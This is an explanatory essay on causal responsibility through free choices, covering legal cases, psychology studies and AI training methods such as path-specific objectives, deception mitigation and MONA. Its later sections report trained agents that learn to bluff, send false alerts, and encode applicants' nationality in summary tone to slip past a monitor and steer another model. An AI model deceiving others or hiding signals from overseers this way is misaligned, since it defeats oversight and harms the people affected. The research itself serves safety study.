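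Kennedy was convicted in November 1997 of supplying the heroin and of manslaughter, and was sentenced to five years for the manslaughter, according to *Regina v Kennedy*, the Court of Appeal's judgment on his first appeal. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, later had to decide when a supplier is guilty of manslaughter if the user freely and voluntarily takes the drug and dies. The Lords answered, "In the case of a fully informed and responsible adult never," as quoted in a later judgment published by The National Archives.

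The Lords quashed the manslaughter conviction in 2007. They held that Bosque had administered the drug himself and that Kennedy had not caused him to take it. They also cited the lawyer Glanville Williams, who had argued that urging someone to act can make the act much more likely without causing it in the way that a stove causes a kettle to boil.

Kennedy remained guilty of supplying heroin. The law can therefore punish someone for creating a danger without holding them responsible for the death that follows.

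### Complicity as a separate route

Sanford Kadish, an American criminal lawyer, argued in *Complicity, Cause and Blame* (1985) that the law needs a doctrine of complicity because it does not treat voluntary acts as the effects of earlier events. The doctrine makes an accomplice liable for another person's crime without requiring that the accomplice caused it. Someone who helps a murderer can therefore be convicted even if the murderer's free choice breaks the causal chain.

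On Kadish's account, it is enough that an accomplice's help could have made a difference to the crime, even if it was not necessary. In an Alabama case from 1894, a judge named Tally stopped a telegram that would have warned a man that his enemies were coming to kill him. The court held that Tally was an accomplice to the killing, without requiring proof that the warning would have saved the man.

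This leaves two routes to liability. A person who acts through someone unfree, such as the deceived nurse, is liable for causing the harm, and a person who helps a free wrongdoer is liable as an accomplice. Neither applied to Kennedy. Bosque injected himself freely, so Kennedy did not cause the harm, and injecting himself was not a crime, so there was no offence for Kennedy to assist.

The assistant in the alert game could likewise escape liability. If the trader sells freely and the sale is legal, the assistant neither causes the loss under Hart and Honoré's principle nor assists a crime. Even if the sale were a crime, complicity generally requires an intention to help bring it about, so an assistant that foresaw the sale but did not intend it might not be liable.

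### Two objections to the principle

The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in "Causing Voluntary Actions", an essay in his collection *Doing and Deserving* (1970), that one person can cause another's voluntary act. In his view, the more predictable the act was, the weaker the reason to treat it as the start of a new causal chain, even if it was fully voluntary.

The model of imperfect reasoning from the section on equilibrium, in which λ measures how reliably an agent chooses the better option, illustrates this. Suppose λ is 1 and the trader knows that an alert is true. The probability of a sale is 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or about 0.98, if selling would earn the trader 4, and about 0.62 if it would earn only 0.5. A well-informed person with a strong reason to act is easy to predict, so Hart and Honoré's principle relieves the assistant of responsibility in the cases where it could best foresee what the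 trader would do.

Michael Moore, a legal philosopher, goes further in *Causation and Responsibility* (2009). He argues that no choice starts a new causal chain. Choices have causes, including people's beliefs, their desires and what others tell them. A choice is one more link between an earlier act and a later harm, although the act's contribution may weaken as the chain gets longer. On this view, Kennedy helped cause Bosque's death, and whether he deserves punishment for it depends largely on how culpable he was. Moore has also argued, against Kadish, that the law does not need a separate category of accomplice liability.

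The principle is hard to do without altogether, and Moore once relied on it himself. In a case discussed in his earlier book *Act and Crime*, police officers took a drunk man named Martin from his home to a public place and then arrested him for being drunk in public. Katz shows in *Proximate Cause in Moore's Act and Crime* that Moore argued Martin's drinking was not the proximate cause of his being drunk in public, because the officers' deliberate act intervened.

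Someone could reply to Moore that choices are free in a stronger sense and have no sufficient cause. That would explain how a choice can start a new causal chain, but not why some choices are exceptions and leave the existing chain unbroken. A bank clerk who hands over money at gunpoint also makes a choice, and might have refused. If free will breaks the chain, the clerk's choice should break it too.

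A better defence of the principle does not depend on metaphysics. If we were responsible for everything that others predictably did with our help, shopkeepers, teachers and journalists would have to supervise the adults they deal with. The principle lets people give each other tools and information without taking on that burden. This is a good moral and practical reason to limit liability, but it does not show that the earlier act had no effect.

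### Three ways to draw a free decision

We can restate the dispute as one about how to draw the trader's decision, T. Suppose the news is true, the assistant sends an alert, the trader sells, and the third party loses.

The simplest approach gives T a structural equation, like any other variable. Its value depends on the alert and on a background variable for the trader's character and mood. If the trader would have held without the alert, the alert is a but-for cause of the loss, as in the previous section. This is close to Moore's view.

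We can instead treat T as a decision the trader makes for reasons, choosing a policy by best response. The assistant's responsibility then depends on whether we ask about one alert, with the trader's rule fixed, or about the assistant's general practice, to which the trader could adapt. It also depends on which equilibrium the agents are playing.

Some philosophers believe that when a person is free in the strongest sense, there is no truth about what they would have done in other circumstances. Robert Adams made a well-known argument for this in the 1970s, in a debate about whether God could know such truths. If he is right, there is no truth about whether this trader would have sold without the alert.

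A causal game fits this third view better than a structural causal game does, because causal games do not support counterfactuals about a particular trader. Earlier, we could only place the expected harm between 0.4 and 0.6 for the trader who sells with probability 0.8 after an alert and 0.4 after silence. On the third view, the expected harm has no exact value within that range.

This doesn't affect an assistant's decision about whether to send an alert, because the assistant needs only the two probabilities. After a loss, though, it means we can say that the assistant exposed the third party to a greater risk, but not that this loss would have been avoided without the alert.

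The heroin case is different because Kennedy provided the means as well as the opportunity. Without the syringe, Bosque could not have injected that dose, whatever he would freely have chosen, so the supply was necessary for that injection even if there are no facts about free choices in other circumstances. But if there are no such facts, we can't claim that the supply was *sufficient*, since there is no fact about whether Bosque was bound to use it. We can't make the same argument about the assistant, because the trader can sell without an alert.

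| How we draw the later decision | Is the alert a but-for cause of the loss? | Is the syringe a but-for cause of that injection? |
|---|---|---|
| structural equation | yes, if the trader would otherwise hold | yes |
| best response | yes if the trader keeps its rule, but perhaps not if it adapts | yes |
| no fact about the alternative | no answer, only a change in probability | yes |

None of these drawings gives us Hart and Honoré's result. To break the chain in the diagram, we would have to delete the arrow from the alert to the trader's decision or the arrow from the decision to the loss. Either deletion would be a mistake, since the trader does see the alert and the sale does cause the loss. We can get their result only by adding a rule to ignore any path through a free and informed decision. This is equivalent to holding the sale fixed, as we did in the previous section to get a direct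 harm of 0 for the assistant.

A MAID still helps because it uses different symbols for decisions and chance events. This shows where a path goes through someone's choice, and so where the rule might apply. But it uses the same arrow for a stove heating a kettle and an alert giving a trader a reason to sell, and the mathematics does not determine whether the two should be treated differently.

### Whether the exceptions appear in the graph

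If we add such a rule, we also need to know when to suspend it. Ideally, we could identify the exceptions from the diagram by checking what the later person observed, which options they had and whether their beliefs were true.

**Deception and mistake.** We can test whether the trader was well enough informed by adding an arrow from the news to the trader's decision and asking whether the trader would have chosen differently. The trader would still have sold after a true alert but would have held after a false one, so its sale after the false alert was not an informed choice. If there is no arrow from the news to the assistant's decision, the assistant does not know whether its alerts are true, so it could not have been lying.

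However, this test is stricter than the law. If Bosque had known that the dose would kill him, he presumably would not have injected it, so his choice was uninformed by this test. But the Lords treated him as fully informed. He knew that he was taking heroin, and Kennedy's warning suggests that he knew about the risk. We have to decide whether an informed choice requires knowing the outcome or only the risk, and we can't determine that from the diagram.

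The test can also be too lenient. The trader's utility does not include the third party's loss, so learning about the loss would not change the trader's decision. The test therefore counts the trader as informed even if the trader has no idea that selling hurts anyone. A judge might reasonably think such a trader did not knowingly do harm.

**Coercion.** We might expect coercion to show up as a lack of options, but someone facing a threat can usually still refuse. We could look at the payoffs instead. Suppose the assistant can attach either a threat or an offer to each alert. Under the threat, the trader pays a fine of 6 for holding after an alert. Under the offer, it gets a bonus of 6 for selling after one. The trader's payoffs after an alert are:

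| News | Threat: sell | Threat: hold | Offer: sell | Offer: hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | 4 | −6 | 10 | 0 |
| false | −4 | −6 | 2 | 0 |

Each of the trader's payoffs is 6 lower under the threat than under the offer, so the trader gains the same amount by selling instead of holding in both cases, 10 if the news is true and 2 if it is false. The trader sells after every alert in both cases, so we can't tell from its behavior whether it faced the threat or the offer. If the assistant's payoffs are also the same in both cases, so are the equilibria.

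We can distinguish the threat from the offer by comparing each with how the trader would have done without an alert. If the news is false, a trader who hears nothing and holds gets 0. The threat leaves it with −4 at best, while the offer leaves it with 2. This works as long as silence is a fair baseline. But suppose a lifeguard refuses to rescue a swimmer who won't pay. The swimmer is better off than he would be with no lifeguard, but worse off than he would be with the rescue the lifeguard owes him. We would have to know what the lifeguard owes before we could choose a baseline and decide whether this is an offer or a threat.

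English courts have faced a similar difficulty in deciding when a victim's own choice is free. In *R v Wallace* (2018), as summarized by PastPaperHero, a study site for law students, a man chose euthanasia after suffering catastrophic injuries in an acid attack. The Court of Appeal held that a jury could still find that the injuries were an operating and significant cause of his death. His decision was considered, but the attack had left him with only terrible alternatives.

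**Incapacity.** We could represent a confused person as someone who often picks the worse option, or a young child as a chance node. But a careless adult may make as many mistakes as a child, and those mistakes would not normally excuse the person who tempted the adult. If we draw the child as a chance node and the adult as a decision node, we have already decided who counts as responsible.

The decorator and a neighbour who notices the unlocked door might both be able to stop the thief by locking it. In the diagram, each has a decision with a path to the theft, but only the decorator has a duty to the owner to guard against it. We could include this duty by making "lock the door" the decorator's default action, but we would have to get that default from the law.

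The diagram is therefore most useful for deception, because we can at least calculate what the later person would have done with better information. For the other exceptions, we can use it to record a judgement we have already made about fairness or duty.

### How people judge these chains

Hart and Honoré based their principle on common sense, so it predicts how ordinary people assign causes. Psychologists have tested several parts of it. Summers reviews this work in *Commonsense Causation in the Law* and concludes that the two main ideas in Hart and Honoré's theory, abnormality and choice, are well supported.

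#### Voluntary acts and physical causes

McClure, Hilton and Sutton (2007), in *Judgments of voluntary and physical causes in causal chains*, ran four experiments on chains that mixed human actions with physical events and ended in a bad outcome, such as a forest fire. In a follow-up, *Selecting explanations from causal chains*, Hilton, McClure and Sutton (2010) asked whether statistical principles could explain why people prefer voluntary causes. When all the events were physical, people tended to choose the most recent one as the cause. When the earlier event was a human action, they tended to choose that action instead. Their preferences matched their judgements of whether a cause was sufficient for the outcome more closely than their judgements of how much it raised the outcome's probability.

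This supports the idea that people treat voluntary acts as special, but it does not show that they stop at the last voluntary act and ignore anyone who acted earlier. Moir (2021), in *Judgments in causal chains*, also points out that this line of research had studied only chains with negative outcomes, so the results might partly reflect a wish to blame someone.

In *Judgments of cause and blame*, Lagnado and Channon (2008) varied whether the people in a causal chain acted intentionally and whether they could foresee the result. In one scenario, a woman gives her sick husband an overdose and then calls an ambulance, but the ambulance centre does not respond and he dies. The overdose could be deliberate or accidental, and so could the failure to respond. Participants consistently blamed the later agent slightly more than the earlier one. If a deliberate later act broke the chain, we would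 expect a much larger difference.

#### When one person instructs another

In Lagnado and Channon's scenario, the ambulance centre did not act because of the overdose. Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado (2024), in *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events*, studied a case where the second person acted on the first one's instructions. Ninety people in the UK read about Adam, who tells a hired attacker, Ben, to assault Veronica. Ben does so and she dies. Participants rated each man from 0 to 100:

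| | Adam, who gave the instructions | Ben, who carried them out |
|---|---|---|
| causal responsibility | 75.0 | 89.9 |
| blame | 83.4 | 91.0 |
| punishment | 79.9 | 87.7 |

Participants gave Ben higher ratings, but they still held Adam largely responsible. The two causal ratings add up to far more than 100, which suggests that people do not naturally divide responsibility for one death into shares of a fixed total.

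In a second study with 99 people, some read a version in which Veronica survives the attack with a permanently damaged leg and later dies when the injury makes her fall down the stairs. Ratings of both men's causal responsibility were lower in this version, but the averages all stayed above 75. The difference was barely statistically significant, and Cheung and colleagues plan to repeat the study.

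Adam and Ben were acting in concert, so these results do not refute Hart and Honoré's principle, which applies only when the two people are not. The results do count against the simpler rule that any free act relieves everyone who acted earlier of responsibility.

#### Coercion and manipulation

People make allowances for coercion. Martin and Cushman (2016) compared an agent who chooses to do the right thing with one who is forced to do it, where both accidentally cause a bad outcome. Participants gave the agent who had a choice a harsher punishment, even though that agent meant well. So people probably don't excuse coerced agents only because they assume those agents meant no harm.

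A manipulator's private intentions can reduce how much people blame the person being manipulated. In Phillips and Shaw's *Manipulating morality* (2015), 78 people read about a government that destroys its own country's food stores. Hungry workers then raid a nearby village and kill people. The government plans all of this to start a war in one version, and destroys the food by accident in the other. The workers don't know about any plan, so their situation is the same in both.

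Participants blamed the workers less when the government had planned the raid (an average rating of 4.35) than when the shortage was accidental (5.32). They blamed the government more when it had planned the raid (6.27 compared with 5.05). This could mean that the government had absorbed some of the workers' blame, so Phillips and Shaw ran a second study with 334 people in which the government always had a plan. The workers attacked either the village the government had in mind or a different one. The government's blame was almost identical in the two versions, but the workers' blame was 3.89 when they followed the plan and 4.27 when they did not. This difference is small, but it is hard to explain as a transfer of blame.

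A final study of 300 people used four stories. Participants were more willing to say that the manipulator "made" the others act when the manipulation was intentional (5.27 compared with 3.51). They did not think the situation itself had a stronger influence in that case.

In a causal diagram, the government's intention affects the workers only through the food shortage. Once we know how severe the shortage is, knowing the intention doesn't help us predict what the workers will do. People's judgements about who made whom act therefore depend on something that has no separate causal influence on the act. In the alert game, this suggests that people might blame the trader less if the assistant sent the alert to get the trader to sell than if it sent it for an archive, although the trader would see the same message and have the same reasons to sell.

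#### When someone else breaks a rule

In *Carter v. Towne*, an American case from 1870, a shopkeeper sold gunpowder to a child. The child's mother and aunt hid it where they knew the child could get it, and the child was injured. The court held that the shopkeeper had not caused the injury because the two women had been negligent. *Causal superseding* (Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues, 2015) uses this case to introduce experiments on whether one person's wrongdoing makes another person seem less of a cause.

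In the first experiment, Sue buys the left half of a pair of bookends and Bill either buys or steals the right half. In the second, Suzy and Billy log on to a computer at the same time, which Billy may or may not have permission to do, and some emails are deleted as a result. In the third, they enter an office with a motion detector. The last replaces the two people with a coin toss and a dice roll, and the roll needed to win is either easy or very hard to get. In the experiments with people, the first person always behaves properly. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the first person or event caused the outcome.

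| Experiment | People recruited | Rating when the other act was normal | Rating when it broke a rule or was unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| bookends | 60 | 4.40 | 3.37 |
| computer | 120 | 4.12 | 2.13 |
| motion detector, both people needed | 240 in total | 4.11 | 2.46 |
| motion detector, either person enough | | 4.62 | 4.53 |
| coin and dice, both needed | 120 in total | 5.19 | 2.88 |
| coin and dice, either enough | | 4.27 | 4.46 |

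Suppose Suzy and Billy set off a detector by entering an office, and Billy had been told to stay out. Suzy seems less of a cause because Billy broke a rule, but only if the detector needs two people. Kominsky and colleagues suggest this is because people imagine a few alternative ways events could have gone, and favour those in which everyone follows the rules. If Billy had stayed out, Suzy alone wouldn't have set off the detector, so her act no longer seems sufficient. If the detector needs only one person, Suzy would have set it off anyway.

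In the computer experiment, the effect also appeared when the deleted emails contained viruses and the outcome was good, so it does not depend on wanting to excuse Suzy from blame. It does not depend on free choice either, because an unlikely dice roll had the same effect as a broken rule.

The loss in the alert game requires both an alert and a sale, so we would expect people to see the assistant as less of a cause if the trader broke a company rule by selling. But Suzy and Billy act independently, while the trader reacts to the assistant. The experiments did not test whether the effect is as strong when the first person prompts the second to break the rule.

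#### What these judgements can establish

Experiments like these are good evidence about how people use the word "cause", so they can support or undermine Hart and Honoré's claim that the law follows common sense. They may also help predict what juries will do. Phillips and Shaw suggest, for example, that jurors could be harsher on a defendant whom the police tempted by accident than on one whom they tempted deliberately. The experiments can also show where the law differs from public opinion. In three experiments in *Causes, Enablers and the Law*, people gave longer prison sentences to those who brought about an outcome than to those who only made it possible, a distinction that the law does not always draw.

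These ratings are much weaker evidence about what caused what. Most participants read a short story online and rated it moments later, and the averages hide how much individuals disagreed. More importantly, the stories stipulate the causal facts. Everyone who read about the food shortage knew that the workers attacked because they were hungry. The ratings differed because participants also considered other things, such as who was in control and who had behaved badly.

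We also cannot learn from a survey whether the principle is fair. If most people thought that Kennedy had caused Bosque's death, the Lords would have departed from common opinion, but we would still have to decide whether someone who hands a drug to an informed adult should go to prison for what that adult does with it.

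## Training an agent to disregard effects that pass through a person

Under Hart and Honoré's principle, a court ignores any causal path that runs through a free and informed decision. A designer could build a similar rule into an agent's objective, so that the agent is not rewarded for what it achieves through a person's choice. The person would still see what the agent does and could react to it, but the agent would gain nothing from the reaction.

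### Measuring an effect along chosen paths

The method starts from the *path-specific effect*, the part of a cause's effect that travels along chosen causal paths. Weinberger's *Path-Specific Effects* discusses a standard example in which birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis through a chemical in the blood but lower it by preventing pregnancy. The total effect combines the two, so it doesn't measure the risk from the chemical alone.

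Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gave the definition that later work uses. He illustrates the difficulty with a patient who takes aspirin only if treated, and whose treatment works only with aspirin. If we make the patient take aspirin in any case, the treatment has a direct effect on recovery. If we instead leave the aspirin at the level the patient would choose without treatment, which is none, the treatment does nothing. Pearl calls this second quantity the *natural* direct effect, and his general definition extends it to any set of paths:

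1. Choose an action x and a reference action x* to compare it with.
2. Choose an *edge-subgraph* g, the set of arrows along which the effect may travel.
3. Work out the value that every variable would take under x*.
4. Recalculate the model under x. Wherever an arrow lies outside g, use the old value from step 3 as the input to the variable it points to.
5. Subtract the outcome under x* from the new outcome.

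Each variable's equation f then becomes

f(new values of parents inside g, old values of parents outside g, u),

where u stands for the background variables. A variable may pass its new value to one child and its old value to another. This is why Pearl describes the method as deactivating paths and not as fixing variables.

One of his applications already involved another agent's decision. A firm considering whether to hide a decision from a competitor needs to know what the decision would achieve if the competitor did not react.

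### Turning the measure into an objective

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) applies Pearl's definition to training agents. A *path-specific objective* counts only the effects that an agent's action has along chosen causal paths. The reference action in Pearl's definition becomes the agent's default action, ā. The *natural response* of a variable, such as a person's choice, is the value it would have had if the agent had taken the default action.

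Let Z be the part of the world that the agent should not use as a means. The agent maximizes

U(a, Z(ā)) − U(ā, Z(ā)).

The second term is the same for every action, so only the first affects the choice. The first term is the agent's utility from action a, calculated as though Z had followed its natural course. If the agent acts repeatedly, we also have to assume some policy for its later actions.

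This provably removes the incentive to control Z. Since Z(ā) does not depend on a, maximizing the objective is the same as maximizing ordinary utility in a diagram with no path from the action to Z. An instrumental control incentive requires a path from the action through Z to the utility, so the agent has no such incentive in that diagram. In a problem with many time steps, we also have to cut the arrows into Z from the rest of the environment, or the action could reach Z indirectly.

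Ward and colleagues' definition of intention uses the same path test, so an agent that optimizes this objective does not intend its effects on Z. But the action still influences Z in the real world, because we cut the arrows only in the calculation, and the agent may change Z systematically while pursuing something else.

### When removing the incentive is enough

Farquhar and colleagues recommend the method for what they call *delicate* state, which is both *subtle*, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for, and *manipulable*, meaning that deliberate attempts to change it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example.

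A state may be subtle for any of five reasons. There may be no ranking of its values that we could ethically write down, or we may not trust designers to describe the ranking. The agent may be able to disable the reward. The law may forbid the reward, as it might if an agent earned money for moving a market price. Finally, we may want to keep roles separate, as we do when we ask judges to apply the law without regard to politics.

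Removing the incentive makes the agent safe only if the state is also *stable*, meaning that actions not intended to influence it are unlikely to have bad side effects. Farquhar and colleagues compare this with a computer system that makes users type out a command before it deletes their files, which prevents accidents but doesn't stop an attacker. A path-specific objective suits such a system because it removes the agent's reason to attack, and the system already prevents accidents.

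One counterexample proves that a state is unstable, but proving stability is much harder. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand competing attempts at persuasion. They add that this could fail if the content a user finds most interesting also happens to be radicalizing, because a system whose only objective is to interest the user will radicalize them anyway.

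### Estimating the natural response

To compute the objective, we need an estimate of what Z would have done under the default. Farquhar and colleagues propose three:

- *Policy baseline*: choose a trusted policy and simulate how Z would develop if the agent followed it.
- *State baseline*: use a rule for how Z usually develops, without simulating any particular policy.
- *Fixed state*: assume that Z stays as it is now.

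The policy baseline is the most principled of the three, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system. The fixed state needs only a record of the present and works best if Z would not have changed much. In all three, the estimate must not depend, even indirectly, on the action we are evaluating, or the incentive returns.

Several older proposals are special cases of this approach. One learns a model of a user's preferences, freezes it, and rewards the agent according to the frozen model, which amounts to a fixed-state estimate. Another, proposed by Taylor in 2016, maximizes a quantity while ignoring any effect through one channel.

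### The first experiments

Farquhar and colleagues' first test is a small game in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person stands on the short path beside a river. The agent can take the long path, take the short path, or barge the person into the water.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| long path | reward 1, game ends | reward 1, game ends |
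| short path | nothing happens | reward 10, game ends |
| barge | person falls in, reward 0 | nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges into the person and then takes the short path, for a reward of 10. With a path-specific objective, the agent calculates its rewards as though the person stayed on the short path. That makes the short path worthless, so the agent takes the long path and gets a reward of 1.

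The agent can still respond to changes that it did not seek. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of the agent that had a 10% chance of acting at random at each step. When it accidentally knocked the person into the river, it then took the short path, since its objective did not penalize benefiting from the accident. Its average reward rose to 1.43. On a separate measure that subtracts 11 for barging, it averaged 0.9, compared with 1 for the agent that made no mistakes and −1 for the ordinary agent.

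The second test uses Krueger, Maharaj and Leike's simulation of content recommendation, which has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Users who click on an article become more likely to return, and all users become more interested in the topics they see. The recommenders learn to predict clicks, and every ten steps the best replace the worst. An ordinary system gradually attracts predictable users and makes their tastes even more predictable.

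Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as acceptable to influence. They then calculated the score for the replacement step as though preferences had followed their natural course. Over 100 random seeds, all three estimates reduced preference drift by similar amounts, the policy baseline slightly more than the others. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, and training took less than 15% longer.

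The simulated users' preferences still drifted. Even completely random recommendations caused some drift, because these users become more interested in anything they see. Accurate recommendations caused more, because an accurate system shows users the same topics more often. The simulated preferences are therefore not stable, and removing the incentive could only slow the drift.

### When the mediator is another agent's decision

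A user's preferences are a state of the world, whereas the trader in the alert game chooses a rule in response to the assistant's rule. We have to fix the trader's rule before we can calculate the trader's natural response. Once every agent's rule is fixed, the game is an ordinary structural causal model, as *Discovering Agents* (2022) sets out formally, and Pearl's definition applies.

In the costly version, suppose the trader sells exactly when an alert comes, and let silence be the assistant's default. The trader's natural response is to hold. The following scores are illustrations calculated for the invented game:

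| News | Assistant | Ordinary payoff | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | alert | 2 | −1 |
| true | silence | 0 | 0 |
| false | alert | −1 | −4 |
| false | silence | 0 | 0 |

Every alert now scores below zero, so the assistant stops sending them. Without information, the trader holds, so the third party never loses. This is the same behaviour as in a silent equilibrium, but the assistant no longer has any reason to leave it. Protecting the third party this way lowers the trader's expected utility from 1 to 0.

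How we estimate the trader's response makes no difference here. The assistant's payoff of 3 from a sale is added to its other payoffs, so if we assume the trader responds the same way to an alert as to silence, a true alert always lowers the assistant's total payoff by 1 and a false one lowers it by 4.

The trader's adaptation can make the third party worse off, though. As we saw when measuring harm, if the news is true with probability 3/4, a trader who knows that no alerts will come sells every time. If we train the assistant against the trader's rule in the alert equilibrium, it stops sending alerts, and the trader starts selling every time. The third party's probability of loss rises from 3/4 to 1, although the assistant has no incentive to cause any sale.

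The same thing can happen when the assistant keeps sending alerts. In the paid version, the assistant gains 2 for every alert. If the chance of true news is again 1/4, the ordinary game has one equilibrium, in which the assistant always sends an alert when the news is true and sends one a third of the time when it is false. The trader sells after a third of the alerts, and the third party loses with probability 1/6.

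With a path-specific objective, a true alert scores 2 and a false one −1, so the assistant sends only true alerts. The trader can then trust them and sells after each one, which raises the third party's probability of loss to 1/4. The assistant's actual average payoff also rises, from 0.75 to 1.25, because it earns more from sales when it no longer tries to cause them.

The trader's decision is therefore unstable in the relevant sense. Each sale harms someone regardless of why the assistant sent the alert, so an honest, indifferent assistant can do more harm than a scheming one.

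### Experiments on deception

In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) applied path-specific objectives to a path through another agent. They used a definition of deception that Ward and other colleagues had developed for structural causal games. Under that definition, one agent deceives another about a claim if the first intentionally causes the second's decision, the second falsely believes the claim, and the first does not believe it.

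In their first game, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It defends or retreats. A second agent sees this action, but not the signaller's strength, and decides whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 for avoiding an attack and 1 for the action that suits its type, which is defending if it is strong and retreating if it is weak. The second agent wants to attack only a weak signaller.

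Without a safeguard, the signaller learned to defend every time. A weak signaller gets a utility of 2 by defending, because the second agent takes it for a strong one. It gets only 1 if it retreats and is attacked. Sahbane and colleagues then removed the arrow from the signaller's action to the second agent's decision during training. The signaller could no longer gain by bluffing, so it learned the honest policy.

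In the second game, the second agent sees a report from the first, then bets on which of three values a hidden variable has. The first agent usually gains when the bet is correct, but 10% of the time it could gain more from a particular wrong bet. All of the first agent's rewards depend on the second agent's bet, so when Sahbane and colleagues cut the path through that bet, every policy was equally good and the first agent learned nothing. It neither deceived the second agent nor gave it useful reports.

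They compared this with *shielding*, in which an agent starts with a policy known to be safe and adopts a better one only if a check of every possible situation finds no deception. The shielded agent learned honest behaviour in both games, including honest reports in the second. In the costly alert game, a shield would allow true alerts, so the trader would keep its information and the third party would still lose a quarter of the time.

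These results show that both methods can work in principle, but the games are very simple. Each has one time step, the second agent's policy stays fixed, and the best policies are easy to find by hand. Checking every situation may also be impractical in a larger game.

### The recanting witness

In the alert game, we can find the natural response by keeping the assistant silent and watching the trader. The problem is harder if the path we want to credit and the path we want to exclude share their first step.

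Suppose the assistant sends an editor either an urgent draft or a routine one, and the editor publishes a text based on it. The text is alarming with probability 2/3 after an urgent draft and 1/3 after a routine one. The trader sells exactly when the text is alarming. The publisher pays the assistant a fee of 3 if the text is alarming and the trader sells, and nothing otherwise.

We want to credit the assistant with the text's direct effect on the fee, but not with its effect through the trader. If the routine draft is the default, an urgent draft should earn the fee only when two things are true: the urgent draft would produce an alarming text, and the routine draft would have produced one too, so that the trader's natural response is to sell. The probability of this combination depends on the editor. Here are two invented editors who fit the facts equally well:

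| What the editor would publish | First editor | Second editor |
|---|---|---|
| alarming text from either draft | 1/3 | 0 |
| alarming text only from the urgent draft | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| alarming text only from the routine draft | 0 | 1/3 |
| calm text from either draft | 1/3 | 0 |
| **average score for an urgent draft** | **1** | **0** |

No experiment can tell the editors apart, because we can send only one of the drafts on any one occasion. A routine draft scores 1 with either editor. If urgent drafts also earned a flat 0.5, the assistant should choose the urgent draft with the first editor and the routine draft with the second, and we could not find out which choice was right.

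Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call a variable like the published text a *recanting witness*. It behaves as though the assistant had sent the urgent draft along one path and the routine draft along another, like a witness who changes their story. Formally, W is a recanting witness for a set of chosen paths if

- a chosen path leads from the action to W,
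- a chosen path leads from W to the outcome, and
- another path from W to the outcome is not among the chosen ones.

Pearl had left open which path-specific effects we can work out from data, and Avin and colleagues answered this for experimental data. Experiments are enough to work out the effect if there is no recanting witness and each background variable affects only one variable in the model. If there is a recanting witness, even the results of every possible experiment are not enough in general. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) states the result the same way. The 2022 article on path-specific objectives accidentally reverses the condition, saying that the effect is unidentifiable when there is no recanting witness, but its conclusion about its own models is correct.

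Avin and colleagues illustrate the result with AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat pneumonia with antibiotics, but pneumonia also affects survival directly. We therefore cannot isolate the effect AZT would have on survival if antibiotic use stayed at the level it would have been without AZT. We can isolate the effect AZT would have if painkiller use were held fixed in the same way, because in their model headaches affect survival only through the painkillers that patients take.

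Agents that act more than once nearly always face this problem, because an action changes the ordinary state of the world, which then affects both the agent's later rewards and the delicate state. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that, beyond a single time step, experiments alone cannot identify the effects their objective depends on.

We can avoid this problem in a simulation by assuming that the hypothetical worlds are independent, though that is hard to justify for a real editor. Linear models also avoid it. For example, if the assistant earned one payment for an alarming text and a separate one for a sale, we could calculate its average score from the two known probabilities. Even a poor estimate removes the incentive to influence the trader if the estimate does not depend on the assistant's choice, but the assistant may learn the wrong behaviour in other respects.

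Recent statistical work has not removed the obstacle. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) still describes such effects as generally unidentifiable without stronger assumptions. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) gives assumptions for estimating an effect along one path with the potential witness held at its default value. In the publishing example, this would mean ignoring every effect of the draft on the text, so the assistant would also lose credit for the fee.

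### Rewarding approval instead of outcomes

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes another method, *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*, which does not require estimating a natural response and can also give an agent a reason to be useful. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize the sum of its present and future rewards. Under MONA, each action earns only its immediate reward plus a score from an overseer, who judges how useful the action is likely to be later. The overseer must not base this score on what actually happens.

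By the path test, an ordinary agent has an instrumental control incentive on every later state and reward. A MONA agent has one only on the current state, the immediate reward and the approval. Later events don't affect what it is trying to maximize, so it has no reason to set up its own future actions.

In one experiment, a language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one based on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality.

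With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. Changing only the nationality changed its decisions. The MONA model scored lower, but about as high as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

In a variation, the researchers made approval depend on another agent's reaction. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let the copy decide on the loan, and used the result as the approval score. The model in training again learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, this time to steer the frozen copy. Shortening the agent's horizon did not prevent this, because the approval score restored the path through the other decision-maker.

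We can apply MONA to the costly alert game by treating the sale as a later event that earns the assistant nothing. Suppose an overseer gives v points of approval for every alert. A true alert is then worth v − 1 to the assistant and a false one v − 4. If v is between 1 and 4, the assistant sends only true alerts, even if the overseer doesn't know whether they are true. If v is above 4, it sends false alerts too. When the assistant sends only true alerts, the trader gets its information back, but the third party again loses a quarter of the time, unless the overseer considers that loss when deciding whether to approve.

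Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA cannot stop an agent from exploiting a flaw in its reward with a single action. It may also keep the agent from finding good strategies that the overseer does not understand. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor in other ways.

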